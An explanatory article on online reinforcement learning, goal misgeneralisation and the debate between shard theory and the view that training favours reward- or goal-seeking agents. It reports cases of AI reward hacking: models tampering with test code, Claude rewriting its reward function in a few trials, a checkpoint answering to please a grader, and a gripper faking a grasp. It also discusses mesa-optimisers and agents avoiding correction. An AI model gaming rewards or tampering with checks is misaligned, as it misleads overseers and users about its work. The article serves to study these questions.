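# Emergent heuristics and controllability in online reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks

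## Online reinforcement learning, open-ended tasks and the question they raise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. The agent may be a character in a video game, a robot arm or a large language model writing code. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to its choice of action. The policy is now usually a neural network. In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects data, including rewards, by acting with its current policy, and training updates the policy on that data.

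Designers write the reward, but training produces the policy, and it can be hard to tell from its behaviour what the policy has learned. It may have learned a set of rules that work in familiar situations, a general pursuit of reward, or an ability to plan toward some goal, which may or may not be the one the designers intended. All three can produce the same behaviour in familiar situations.

### The training loop

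*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop that nearly all the standard algorithms share. The agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. After some number of steps, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with better results more probable. The updated policy then acts differently in the environment, so it meets different situations, which supply the data for the next update. For example, a game agent that has just learned to jump the first pit begins to see the second one.

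Learning from a fixed dataset lacks that last step. In offline reinforcement learning, another policy gathers the data before training begins, and the learner never interacts with the environment. If the dataset contains no second pit, more training will not add one. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model has the same limitation, because it trains the model to reproduce answers that somebody has already written.

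Experiments on language models suggest that the difference is large. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared fine-tuning a mathematics model on correct answers sampled from the model before training with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled from the current model during training. The two methods scored about the same early on, because the current model had hardly changed, but the online version later scored clearly higher. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) kept the training objective constant and varied only the data. Training on fresh samples shortened the model's reasoning without reducing accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset shortened it only modestly and hurt performance badly.

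The source of the training data also affects how well a model keeps its older skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025) both found that language models lose fewer of these skills under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning on fixed data, and both traced this mainly to the model's training on its own outputs. *RL's Razor* also tested whether learning from wrong answers as well as right ones explains the difference, and found that it does not. None of these experiments measured goals, but they do establish that the source of the data has effects separate from those of the training objective.

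### What the update uses

An agent starts on square 5 of a ten-square corridor, and each move takes it one square left or right. A coin on square 10 gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives a reward. The episode ends when the agent touches the coin or after 30 moves.

One run through the corridor is a trajectory, written $\tau$: the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ at times $t = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. The training objective $J$ is the total reward $R(\tau)$ of each trajectory, weighted by how probable the current policy makes it:

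$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),\qquad p_\theta(\tau)=\Big[\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\times\Big[\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The environment determines the other two factors: $\rho_0$ is the probability of the starting state, and $P$ is the probability that an action leads to a particular next state.

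To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises it fastest. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Its main step is to take the logarithm of $p_\theta(\tau)$, which turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero and they drop out. What remains, after one refinement, is the policy gradient:

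$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over trajectories that the current policy produces. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is the expected return after taking $a_t$ in $s_t$, minus the policy's average return from $s_t$. The raw derivation uses the whole trajectory's reward instead of $A_t$, but using the advantage reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

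Suppose an untrained policy in the corridor goes left or right with equal probability and has averaged a return of 4 from square 5. On one run it steps right from that square and ends up with the coin. The estimated advantage of that step is 10 − 4 = 6, so the update makes "right on square 5" more probable. If the policy keeps one adjustable score for each move on each square, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability from 0.50 to about 0.65.

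Every term in the sum pairs an action the policy tried with a state it reached, so if no run visited square 3, no term concerns square 3. Training may still change behaviour on square 3, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every square. But training never checks those changes against a reward, and most of the uncertainty about trained agents comes from them.

Two algorithms built on this gradient recur throughout the field. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which takes several update passes over each fresh batch of experience and removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, from its value when the batch was collected. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the separate network that estimates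 average returns and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer receives a reward of 1, GRPO assigns the correct ones an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or none is, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The model also receives no reward for a solution it never samples.

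### Open-ended, multimodal and planning tasks

The corridor is a closed task, with one layout, one coin and one best route. An open-ended task has no single fixed solution or end point, and its environment keeps presenting new situations. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes agents in this setting as having no predefined final objective. The usual example is Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, build and fight in a newly generated world. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it as a testbed because its tasks range from basic motor control to long-range strategy.

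A multimodal task has more than one kind of input, typically images and text. For example, STEVE-1, one of the Minecraft agents that *GROW* (2026) discusses, receives a written instruction and the raw pixels of the screen, and has to connect the instruction to what the screen shows.

In a planning task, the best first move depends on moves much later in the task. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planning in such a game as a search for a sequence of future actions that achieves a goal. However, an agent may solve many levels of a planning task like Sokoban without planning, if rules of thumb are enough to solve them.

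### Four meanings of "the goal"

Talk about what an agent was "trained to do" runs together four things that can differ even in the corridor.

The designers intend to build an agent that collects coins, wherever the coins are. The reward function is the rule in the code that gives a reward of 10 when the agent touches a coin. The training objective, $J$, is the average reward over the trajectories that the current policy produces in the training levels. The agent's goal, if it has one, is the outcome that its behaviour tends toward in both familiar and new situations.

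The reward function can differ from what its designers intended. If a bug rewarded the same coin twice, an agent that exploited it would get high reward in a way nobody intended, which is reward hacking. Less obviously, the training objective also differs from the reward function. The reward function would give a reward of 10 for a coin on square 2, but this case has no weight in the training objective because it never occurs in the training levels.

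The policy "go right" always steps right, while the policy "get the coin" steps toward the coin. In training, both take the same five steps from square 5 to square 10 and collect a reward of 10. They visit the same states, choose the same actions and receive the same rewards, so no amount of data from these levels favours one over the other. Which one training produces depends on factors such as which is easier for the network to represent and the network's random starting weights.

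Then the designers move the coin to square 2. An agent that follows "get the coin" still earns 10, while one that follows "go right" walks to the far wall and stays there until time runs out, earning 0. If the coin is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares other than the start, the agent that goes right picks it up in passing on the five squares to the right of the start and misses it on the four to the left, so it earns an average of 50/9, or about 5.56.

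| Where the coin lies | Return of "go right" | Return of "get the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Square 10, as in every training level | 10 | 10 |
| Square 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Any of the nine free squares, at random | 5.56 | 10 |
| Square 10 in 98% of levels, random in 2% | 9.91 | 10 |

The last row shows that two random levels in a hundred are enough to break the tie. "Get the coin" then scores higher on the training objective, though by less than one per cent.

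### The CoinRun experiment

The historical case is CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on these levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and then tested them on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

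Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation: in new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. This competence distinguishes it from ordinary failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and accumulated negative reward, although its observations included that reward. This was not reward hacking, because the reward function was correct and the agent scored badly on it, whereas a reward hacker scores well.

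In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end. On 50,000 test levels with the coin moved, the agent got it 59.13% of the time. A script that only moves and jumps rightward at random got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lies on the way, much as in the corridor. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from dodging monsters and lava better. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents were slightly more likely to get the coin than a policy that couldn't see it, so the agents may still be weakly drawn to the coin.

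The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part of the model that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same rewards. The definition used by Shah and colleagues allows for this, since it requires only that behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the network represent one.

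Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents went for the coin far more often in tests when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. They also argue that complex environments are full of proxies, which are things that go along with reward and are easier to learn than the intended goal. The variety in open-ended training might help by removing some proxies, but it also introduces others, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

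### Environment against objective: a partly false contrast

The environment and the objective shape such agents only in combination, although CoinRun can suggest that the environment does so instead of the objective. The objective $J$ already contains the environment, in the factors $\rho_0$ and $P$. These factors drop out of the derivative, but they still help determine which trajectories occur, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Reward affects the policy only through experience, and that experience changes the policy only through differences in reward, so the gradient vanishes when every attempt scores the same.

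The slogan holds only as a claim that the reward function alone does not determine what an agent learns. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid game that pays +1 for an apple and −1 for a collision with a monster. Shields give protection but no reward. The researchers used the same reward function for all agents and varied only the length of the training episodes. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, long enough for the monsters to be gone. In long test episodes, the agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the last monster had disappeared, and so collected fewer apples. The agents trained on longer episodes switched to collecting apples.

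Online learning adds a further complication, because the policy partly creates its own environment. In another of their games, the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most of its worlds and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave enough standing. The treeless worlds entered the training data because the agent had improved, not because a designer had included them.

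### A testable form of the question

An experiment can test what the agent will do when things that occurred together in training are separated, and the candidate answers give different predictions. There is no obvious experiment for finding out what the agent really wants.

One candidate is a heuristic, a learned rule that works in the situations where training reinforced it, without computing what is best overall. "Go right" is a heuristic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives another example, a coding model's habit of always marking difficult tests to be skipped. Planning, by contrast, means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their consequences. Researchers disagree about how explicit this has to be. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) notes that many definitions require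 deliberation with a model of the environment, and asks whether an agent without a built-in model could still count as planning.

The candidates are easy to tell apart in the corridor. If the coin is moved to square 2, an agent following the heuristic still steps to the right. If the direct way is blocked and a side passage added, an agent that plans toward coins takes the detour, even if it never saw one in training. A reward-seeking agent, which chooses actions according to its beliefs about what the reward process favours, would leave the coin alone once it believed that coins no longer brought reward. Real agents may well combine these, following a rule in one situation and a plan in another, so the explanation for a single network's behaviour can differ between situations.

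The first of two practical measures is predictability, which is how well somebody can forecast behaviour in new situations from the training history, the situation itself or the network's internals. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it through outcomes such as performance and safety, and points out that forecasting every action is often neither possible nor needed. A forecaster who reads only the corridor's reward function and assumes that the agent goes for coins expects a reward of 10 per level when the coin is placed at random. If the agent has instead learned "go right", the forecast is 4.44 too high. Watching the agent in one level with the coin on square 2 would remove most of that error.

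Controllability is how reliably a deliberate intervention changes behaviour as intended, including in new situations, without unwanted side effects. Published definitions tend to require less. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses a definition based on how effectively engineering interventions change a system's behaviour. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses "controllability" for constraints on behaviour over a given set of test situations, and a separate term for corrections that generalise instead of fixing a single case.

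That gap can easily arise. Suppose the designers notice the trouble with square 2 and add training levels with the coin there. The agent may learn to get the coin wherever it lies, and earn 10, or it may learn "go right, unless the coin is on square 2". The second policy passes every test the designers have thought of, but earns 6.67 when the coin is placed at random.

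## The view that reward leaves behind context-bound heuristics

Some researchers expect most systems trained with reinforcement learning to act on a collection of rules like "go right, unless the coin is on square 2", each tied to the kind of situation in which it once earned reward. This view draws heavily on the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* by Alex Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout. That year, Quintin Pope and Turner developed the idea into shard theory, an account of how values form in people and might form in artificial networks.

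### Reward as an update

Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a well-trained agent wants reward, although this is a natural assumption because textbooks describe the method as learning to maximise a numerical reward. Reward enters the policy gradient only through the advantage $A_t$. The corridor agent never observes $A_t$, and its network can learn to collect coins without representing it.

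Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the presses strengthen rules such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. But training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would do so. If the robot had already been choosing actions by predicting which ones would earn a press, each press would have strengthened that way of choosing.

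The first version of the essay described reward as strengthening whatever computations preceded it. A few months later, Turner corrected this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The original description is not true of policy gradients in general, because the gradient can also change parts of the network that played no role in choosing the rewarded action, if changing them makes that action more probable.

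Looking back in 2025, Turner separated three claims: reward is not by definition an agent's goal, a reward function in a realistic setting does not represent a goal, and systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise the reward signal. The third claim is a forecast. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* endorses the essay's main claims in narrower terms.

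### From a sip of juice to competing rules

Pope and Turner begin shard theory with three assumptions about the brain: the fine wiring of the cortex is mostly random at first, the brain learns by predicting its own inputs, and simple inborn circuits supply reward. Their main example is a baby with a circuit that produces reward when the baby is hungry and tastes sugar.

The baby happens to sip from a juice pouch within reach. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier activity to strengthen, makes the baby more likely to grab a pouch when one is in the centre of its view. This is only a reflex, and the baby cannot yet look for juice. Meanwhile, its predictive learning is building a rough model of the room. One day the pouch is behind the baby, who happens to turn round, sees it and grabs it. Turning preceded the reward, so credit assignment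 strengthens turning as well. Because the baby's model already included the pouch behind it, that knowledge can come to trigger the new rule, even when no juice is in sight.

Pope and Turner call the growing collection of juice rules a shard. They define a shard as the computations that certain contexts activate and that similar past reinforcement produced. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* starts from this definition. A shard may be as simple as a reflex, or it may use the agent's model of the world to compare plans.

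David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) explains why an agent should acquire many such rules. Suppose credit assignment strengthens everything that was active in the 30 seconds before a reward but inactive just before those 30 seconds. When a crying baby gets a lollipop, this crude method strengthens the crying, the reaching and the response to a bright red disc, along with some accidental twitches. The twitches stay minor tics because, unlike the other rules, they don't reliably lead to more lollipops. The other rules each keep some influence, and one can trigger another, as when crying brings the red disc close enough to set off the reaching.

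Several shards can be active at once. If the baby has juice on one side and a friendly adult on the other, turning back and forth gets it neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this process as bidding. Each shard makes a plan more or less likely, depending on whether the baby's model predicts that the plan leads to the thing the shard formed around. They do not specify how the bids combine.

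The corridor can illustrate bidding in its simplest form. Suppose training has left two rules, and the agent takes whichever step has the higher bid. "Go right" always has a bid of 2. "Step toward the coin" has a bid of 3 when the coin is at most two squares away and 1 when it is farther away. In the training levels both rules favour the same steps, so the agent looks as if it has a single goal. It turns left to collect a coin on square 3, but walks right if the coin is on square 2, one square farther away. If the coin is equally likely to be on any of the nine free squares, the agent collects it on seven of them and averages 7.78, compared with 5.56 for "go right" alone.

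The juice example also shows why Pope and Turner don't expect a general desire for reward. The juice shard formed around juice. If the child later learned that an electrode could stimulate its sugar-reward circuit directly, its model would predict a future with less juice, so the juice shard would bid against using the electrode.

### What the view predicts

If an agent's rules come from its experience, the order of that experience should matter. If a second coin, worth 20, were on square 1 of the corridor, an agent that happened to find the coin on square 10 first might soon be stepping right 99% of the time on every square. It would then reach square 1 about once in 100 million runs, so its updates would almost never include the larger reward. An agent that found the coin on square 1 first would settle on going left. Some algorithms have been proven to converge on the best policy, but the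 proofs assume much more thorough exploration. Turner adds that an agent in the real world could not explore so thoroughly, since an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

The view also predicts that one agent will pursue different things in different contexts. Many people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning nearby, yet would not give the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this to a history in which people were rewarded for helping children mostly in person. They explain the habit of avoiding the sweets aisle in a similar way. Avoidance makes sense if the sight of sweets activates a rule that the person's other rules would have trouble overriding. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes would have no reason to avoid the aisle, since it could walk through and buy nothing.

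The theory also implies that a cue that never accompanied relevant reinforcement should have no special effect. As an example, Pope and Turner invent the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, then reject it because they can find no history of reinforcement that would produce such a rule. One reader replied that such a history is easy to make up, since sunflowers stand for nature and nature might have become linked to timidity. The reply is fair, because nobody has a full record of a person's childhood and one can invent a plausible past for almost any behaviour. Artificial agents are better test cases because developers can log every reward and write down their predictions before looking at the behaviour, as Turner later did with a network trained to find cheese in mazes.

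### The missing definition

From the start, critics have asked for a formal statement of the theory. Without one, it is unclear how to find or count shards in a network, or whether a shard differs from a small agent that has its own goal and is active only in some contexts. Turner has replied that an informal theory can still yield predictions that others can check. That is true, but when such a prediction fails, the failure may show only that someone applied the theory badly.

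*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes a way to find shards in the training record. Researchers would save the parameter updates made during reinforcement learning and use them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each item of data down into a few recurring components. Each component would count as a shard, and the updates containing it would count as the similar reinforcement events behind that shard. The proposal is untested, and the amount of data is an obstacle, since 100,000 updates to a model with a billion parameters would take up about 200 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The updates might also fail to break down into a small number of components, although there is evidence that reinforcement learning changes language models quite sparsely. Even if the method worked, researchers would need experiments to find out which situations activate each component.

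Another complaint is that shard theory's new vocabulary adds little, because it was already widely accepted that networks learn context-dependent behaviour. One commenter compared the theory with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose value network presumably responds to context too, and asked what shard theory predicts beyond that. Turner answers that people who call networks bundles of heuristics usually mean shallow statistical associations, whereas shard theory is about rules that connect with one another until they amount to intelligent behaviour. This gives the theory more content but makes it harder to contrast with planning.

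### Whether the heuristics last

In replies to his critics, Turner applied the picture of context-bound heuristics to the early and middle stages of training an advanced system. In later stages, according to shard theory, a shard that can plan may steer the agent away from the cues that activate its rivals, as a person who wants to stay sober avoids the bar. The rivals then receive no further reinforcement and lose influence. Udell expects capable shards to reach something like bargains with each other, and notes that perfect bargaining would make the agent resemble a maximiser of a single blended utility function, a fixed ranking of possible outcomes.

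Shard theory therefore allows for agents that plan toward stable goals, so finding planning in a trained network would not refute it. The dispute would then be over what the goals are. Pope and Turner would expect them to come from the things that training reinforced early on, such as coins or juice, and not from reward itself. Some critics think the theory's supporters have put too much effort into attacking the idea of a single-minded maximiser and too little into explaining how a coherent agent emerges from shards. The lack of such an explanation limits how far anyone can extrapolate from heuristics in small game agents to more capable systems.

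### Whether training can favour reward after all

The main objection is that training should favor agents that seek reward. An agent that understands its situation and does whatever it expects to be rewarded should score at least as well as one that tries to complete the task, and better whenever something other than completing the task earns more reward. Turner replied that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. In the original corridor, an agent that seeks reward has no advantage over one that seeks coins or simply goes right. Critics answer that more varied training breaks these correlations one by one, which lowers the scores of agents that rely on them but not of agents that seek reward itself.

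In the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern gives an example that uses exactly the kind of training algorithm Turner's essay covers. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. In a second case, the same algorithm trains a recurrent network, which has a memory. This network sees its past rewards, and the rewarded lever changes many times during training. After a change, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, with no update to its parameters.

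Gwern's explanation is that the recurrent network has learned to estimate whether a swap has happened. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that a swap has happened start at 1 to 99. A failure to pay is four times as likely on the bad lever, so each one multiplies the odds by four. Ignoring the small chance of another swap in the meantime, the odds are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so the other lever is then more likely to pay.

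The example refutes any argument that an agent cannot pursue reward because its training algorithm merely strengthens actions. It does not show that agents will choose reward over their tasks, because in a game of levers getting the reward is the task. It does suggest that we should expect an agent to track reward when it can observe its rewards and the action that earns them keeps changing. Gwern also points out that learning can replace planning with simple rules. Planning takes a lot of computation, so once a planner has found a good solution, a rule that reproduces it with less computation may take over.

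Turner has since given up part of his original case because of language models. In the 2022 essay, he assumed that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before an agent had any concept of reward. A language model has already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner adds that models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and that developers could probably make a model prioritise reward just by telling it to. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

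Turner does not accept ordinary reward hacking as a counterexample. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but this does not show that it cares about the reward signal. People who accept a bribe already want money, but Turner says in a comment on models that hack tests that the AI does not start out wanting reward and is only updated by it. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that this result covers only tampering and that nobody had a reliable test for subtler kinds of reward optimisation.

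A commenter on *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* writes that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem driven to "solve the task" and will try new tricks to do it, including tampering with test code. Their version of solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, though the commenter doubts that the tendency extends much beyond certain coding contexts. If the commenter is right, this tendency is both a context-bound drive and a partial pursuit of reward.

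More recently, OpenAI reported that a late training checkpoint was asked for an odd number and answered 4, after stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model put the apparent grader ahead of the task, which is the choice Turner's definition describes, although one example does not show that it would do so reliably. Turner's published conditions for conceding the forecast are stricter than the definition. The model must prefer reward to the task more than 70% of the time across varied contexts, and it must also try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that gave every grader whatever answer it seemed to reward, without tampering or deceiving, might not meet the second condition. Turner's forecast could therefore come true even if models became reward-driven in a way that matters to their users.

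### The dispute over human values

Pope and Turner use people as evidence because people are the only known general intelligence that learns from reward. Critics from behaviour genetics object that they treat the newborn mind as too blank. Twin studies find substantial genetic influence on political and religious values, and for some traits, such as intelligence, the influence grows with age. Turner replies that a heritable trait need not be hard-wired. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for it, so genes may instead adjust how different parts of the brain learn.

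That reply works less well for some animal behaviour. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to cues for extremely salty water, apparently without ever having been rewarded for seeking it. Hormonal changes in pregnancy prepare a first-time mother to care for her young. These cases suggest that bodily state can change what an animal pursues without new reinforcement. People also acquire many of their aims by imitation and instruction, which Pope and Turner acknowledge their initial account leaves out.

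A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* with a background in neuroscience disputes the observation that people don't simply chase reward, arguing that they do, but badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfectly rewarding experiences. The contributor argues that they refuse because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs the pleasures they would gain, and that a more capable reasoner would be more likely to accept.

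Even if this account of people were wrong, artificial agents could still form shards, since many game agents begin with random parameters. Language models, however, have already learned habits and concepts from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so a forecast based only on their reward history would leave out much of what formed them.

### Shaping an agent through its experience

For Turner, designing a reward function means deciding which behaviour to strengthen and when, and the function need not describe a perfect world. In the corridor, doubling the reward for the coin would still reward "go right" and "get the coin" equally, whereas moving the coin in some training levels would make their rewards differ. Changing the network directly could also work. In the agent with two bids, cutting the bid of "go right" from 2 to 0.5 would let the coin rule win everywhere and raise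 the average return from 7.78 to 10. Behaviour in the original training levels would stay the same, so the designers could not use those levels to check whether they had cut the right bid.

Designers choose which behaviour to reward, but they cannot directly choose why the system behaves that way. In a well-known failure of training from human feedback, a robot gripper learned to position itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Critics worry that such rewards teach deception. Turner replies that the rewards strengthen whatever produced the movement, which may have had nothing to do with deception. Turner may be right, but the gripper still does not hold the object, and the designers cannot tell from the approved videos what else it has learned.

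Udell concludes, more hopefully, that alignment need not be all or nothing. If training gave an agent some drives that matched human values along with many that did not, the matching ones could still influence its decisions. Udell argues that even a small share of influence over a very large future would be worth a great deal. The corridor agent is partly aligned, since it collects seven of the nine coins. However, the argument depends on the good drives surviving as the agent becomes more capable, and a drive that works only as a reflex might lose its influence to one that works through planning. Udell also thought it more likely than not that shard theory would fail as a research programme.

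Designers may have the most influence over an agent before it understands its own training, because after that it could avoid experiences that would change what it pursues. Udell describes a student who similarly turns down a place at a prestigious law school because the life it leads to would make the student more selfish. But a language model may already know a good deal about how developers train AI systems before its first reinforcement learning update.

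## The view that training favours a general pursuit of reward or of goals

An agent that follows a rule such as "go right" loses reward only on levels where the rule fails. Varied training keeps including such levels, so several researchers conclude that it should instead favour an agent that has a goal and works out how to reach it in each new situation. They disagree about whether that goal would be reward, something that usually accompanies reward, or something unrelated that the agent can serve by earning reward for now.

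### The argument from generality

Storing a separate response for every situation soon becomes impractical. The ten-square corridor has 90 arrangements of agent and coin, so a table could cover them all. A ten-by-ten grid has 9,900, and adding one movable block raises the number to 970,200. An agent that can search a map for a route to the coin needs no table. This comparison exaggerates the gap between storing responses and searching, because one learned rule can cover many arrangements, but the gap grows with every feature that can vary.

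Thane Ruthenis's post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training pushes agents toward representing what the reward function rewards and pursuing that directly. Ruthenis grants that heuristics are often the better design, since they are fast and some tasks, such as a calculator's arithmetic, don't require goals. But Ruthenis argues that a set of heuristics in effect aims at a stand-in for reward. If an agent trains in a varied enough collection of complex environments, including some unlike any it has seen before, pursuing the stand-in will score badly in at least one of them. Training will then change the agent. The end point would be a wrapper-mind, an agent in which one fixed goal directs all other thinking.

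Ruthenis also argues that such an agent would pursue nothing else. Some environments leave it short of resources, and it cannot know beforehand which ones. In the corridor, an agent that spends four moves wandering still gets the coin if it has 30 moves, but fails if it has six. Training therefore weakens competing aims and strengthens the habit of gathering whatever might help later.

A commenter on the post replies that an agent's organisation and its aims are separate questions. A clever agent with some other aim could recognise what training rewards and score as well as an agent that wants reward, so selecting by score would not separate the two. Agents can also escape correction by ceasing to explore. The commenter calls the argument nearly circular, because whenever training produced an agent with a different goal, one could say that the environments had not been varied enough. Ruthenis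 accepts that real training only approximates the ideal. The commenter doubts that it comes close enough to matter, because the necessary variety might take a trillion episodes, and a capable agent might settle on a stand-in goal during the first million and then avoid further change.

Ruthenis then offered a more plausible version of the argument. If no set of rules that fits in the agent's memory can cover its environment, the agent has to produce new rules as it goes, and training will favour machinery for doing so. The commenter agreed, but saw no reason why this machinery should govern the agent. A rule such as "in an unfamiliar place, work out how to get back to a familiar one" could call on it when necessary. Another reply, in the discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper Minds*, points out that a network could form the goal "win this game of Go" on seeing a Go board, without representing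 reward anywhere. The argument from generality gives good reason to expect flexible problem-solving, but much weaker reason to expect any particular goal behind it.

### How rules could turn into goals

Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes how an agent that follows rules might come to pursue a goal. It starts, like shard theory, with an agent that relies on heuristics and earns perhaps half of the available reward. The environment is too complicated for fixed rules, so training builds a general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a model of the world and a desired state and returns actions that should bring that state about.

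Ruthenis gives two reasons why training would not immediately make reward the target of this search. The agent may have no concept of the reward process, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. The old rules also contain know-how that the search cannot access, so bypassing them would lower the agent's score at first. Because training works by small improvements, it keeps the rules, which then determine which problems the search solves.

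Later, the agent applies the search to its own rules. It observes what triggers each rule and what the rule tends to bring about, infers the rule's purpose, and merges these purposes into broader ones. Ruthenis calls the merging "value compilation" and gives the example of a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. The man concludes that he really values high status, and from then on would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. *Value systematization* describes a similar process, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

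The result depends on the order in which reactions become active. A person who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but lives where there are few spiders, may decide they like spiders and later discover that live ones frighten them. If all three reactions had been equally active from the start, the person might have formed a less favourable opinion. Ruthenis therefore expects a trained agent to end up with some proxy for reward, but leaves open whether anyone could predict which one.

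This is a thought experiment, and most of its examples come from human life. The final merger is the weakest step, because an agent could keep both a general search procedure and several separate aims, as most people seem to.

### Goals inside a trained network

Much of the vocabulary for such agents comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its human designer did the searching. A learning algorithm is an optimiser, and if the network it produces is one too, that network is a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. As in CoinRun, the mesa-objective may differ from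 reward but coincide with it in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might search for routes to red things. By this definition, a corridor agent that compares possible routes is a mesa-optimiser, but one that simply steps toward the coin is not, even if it collects every coin.

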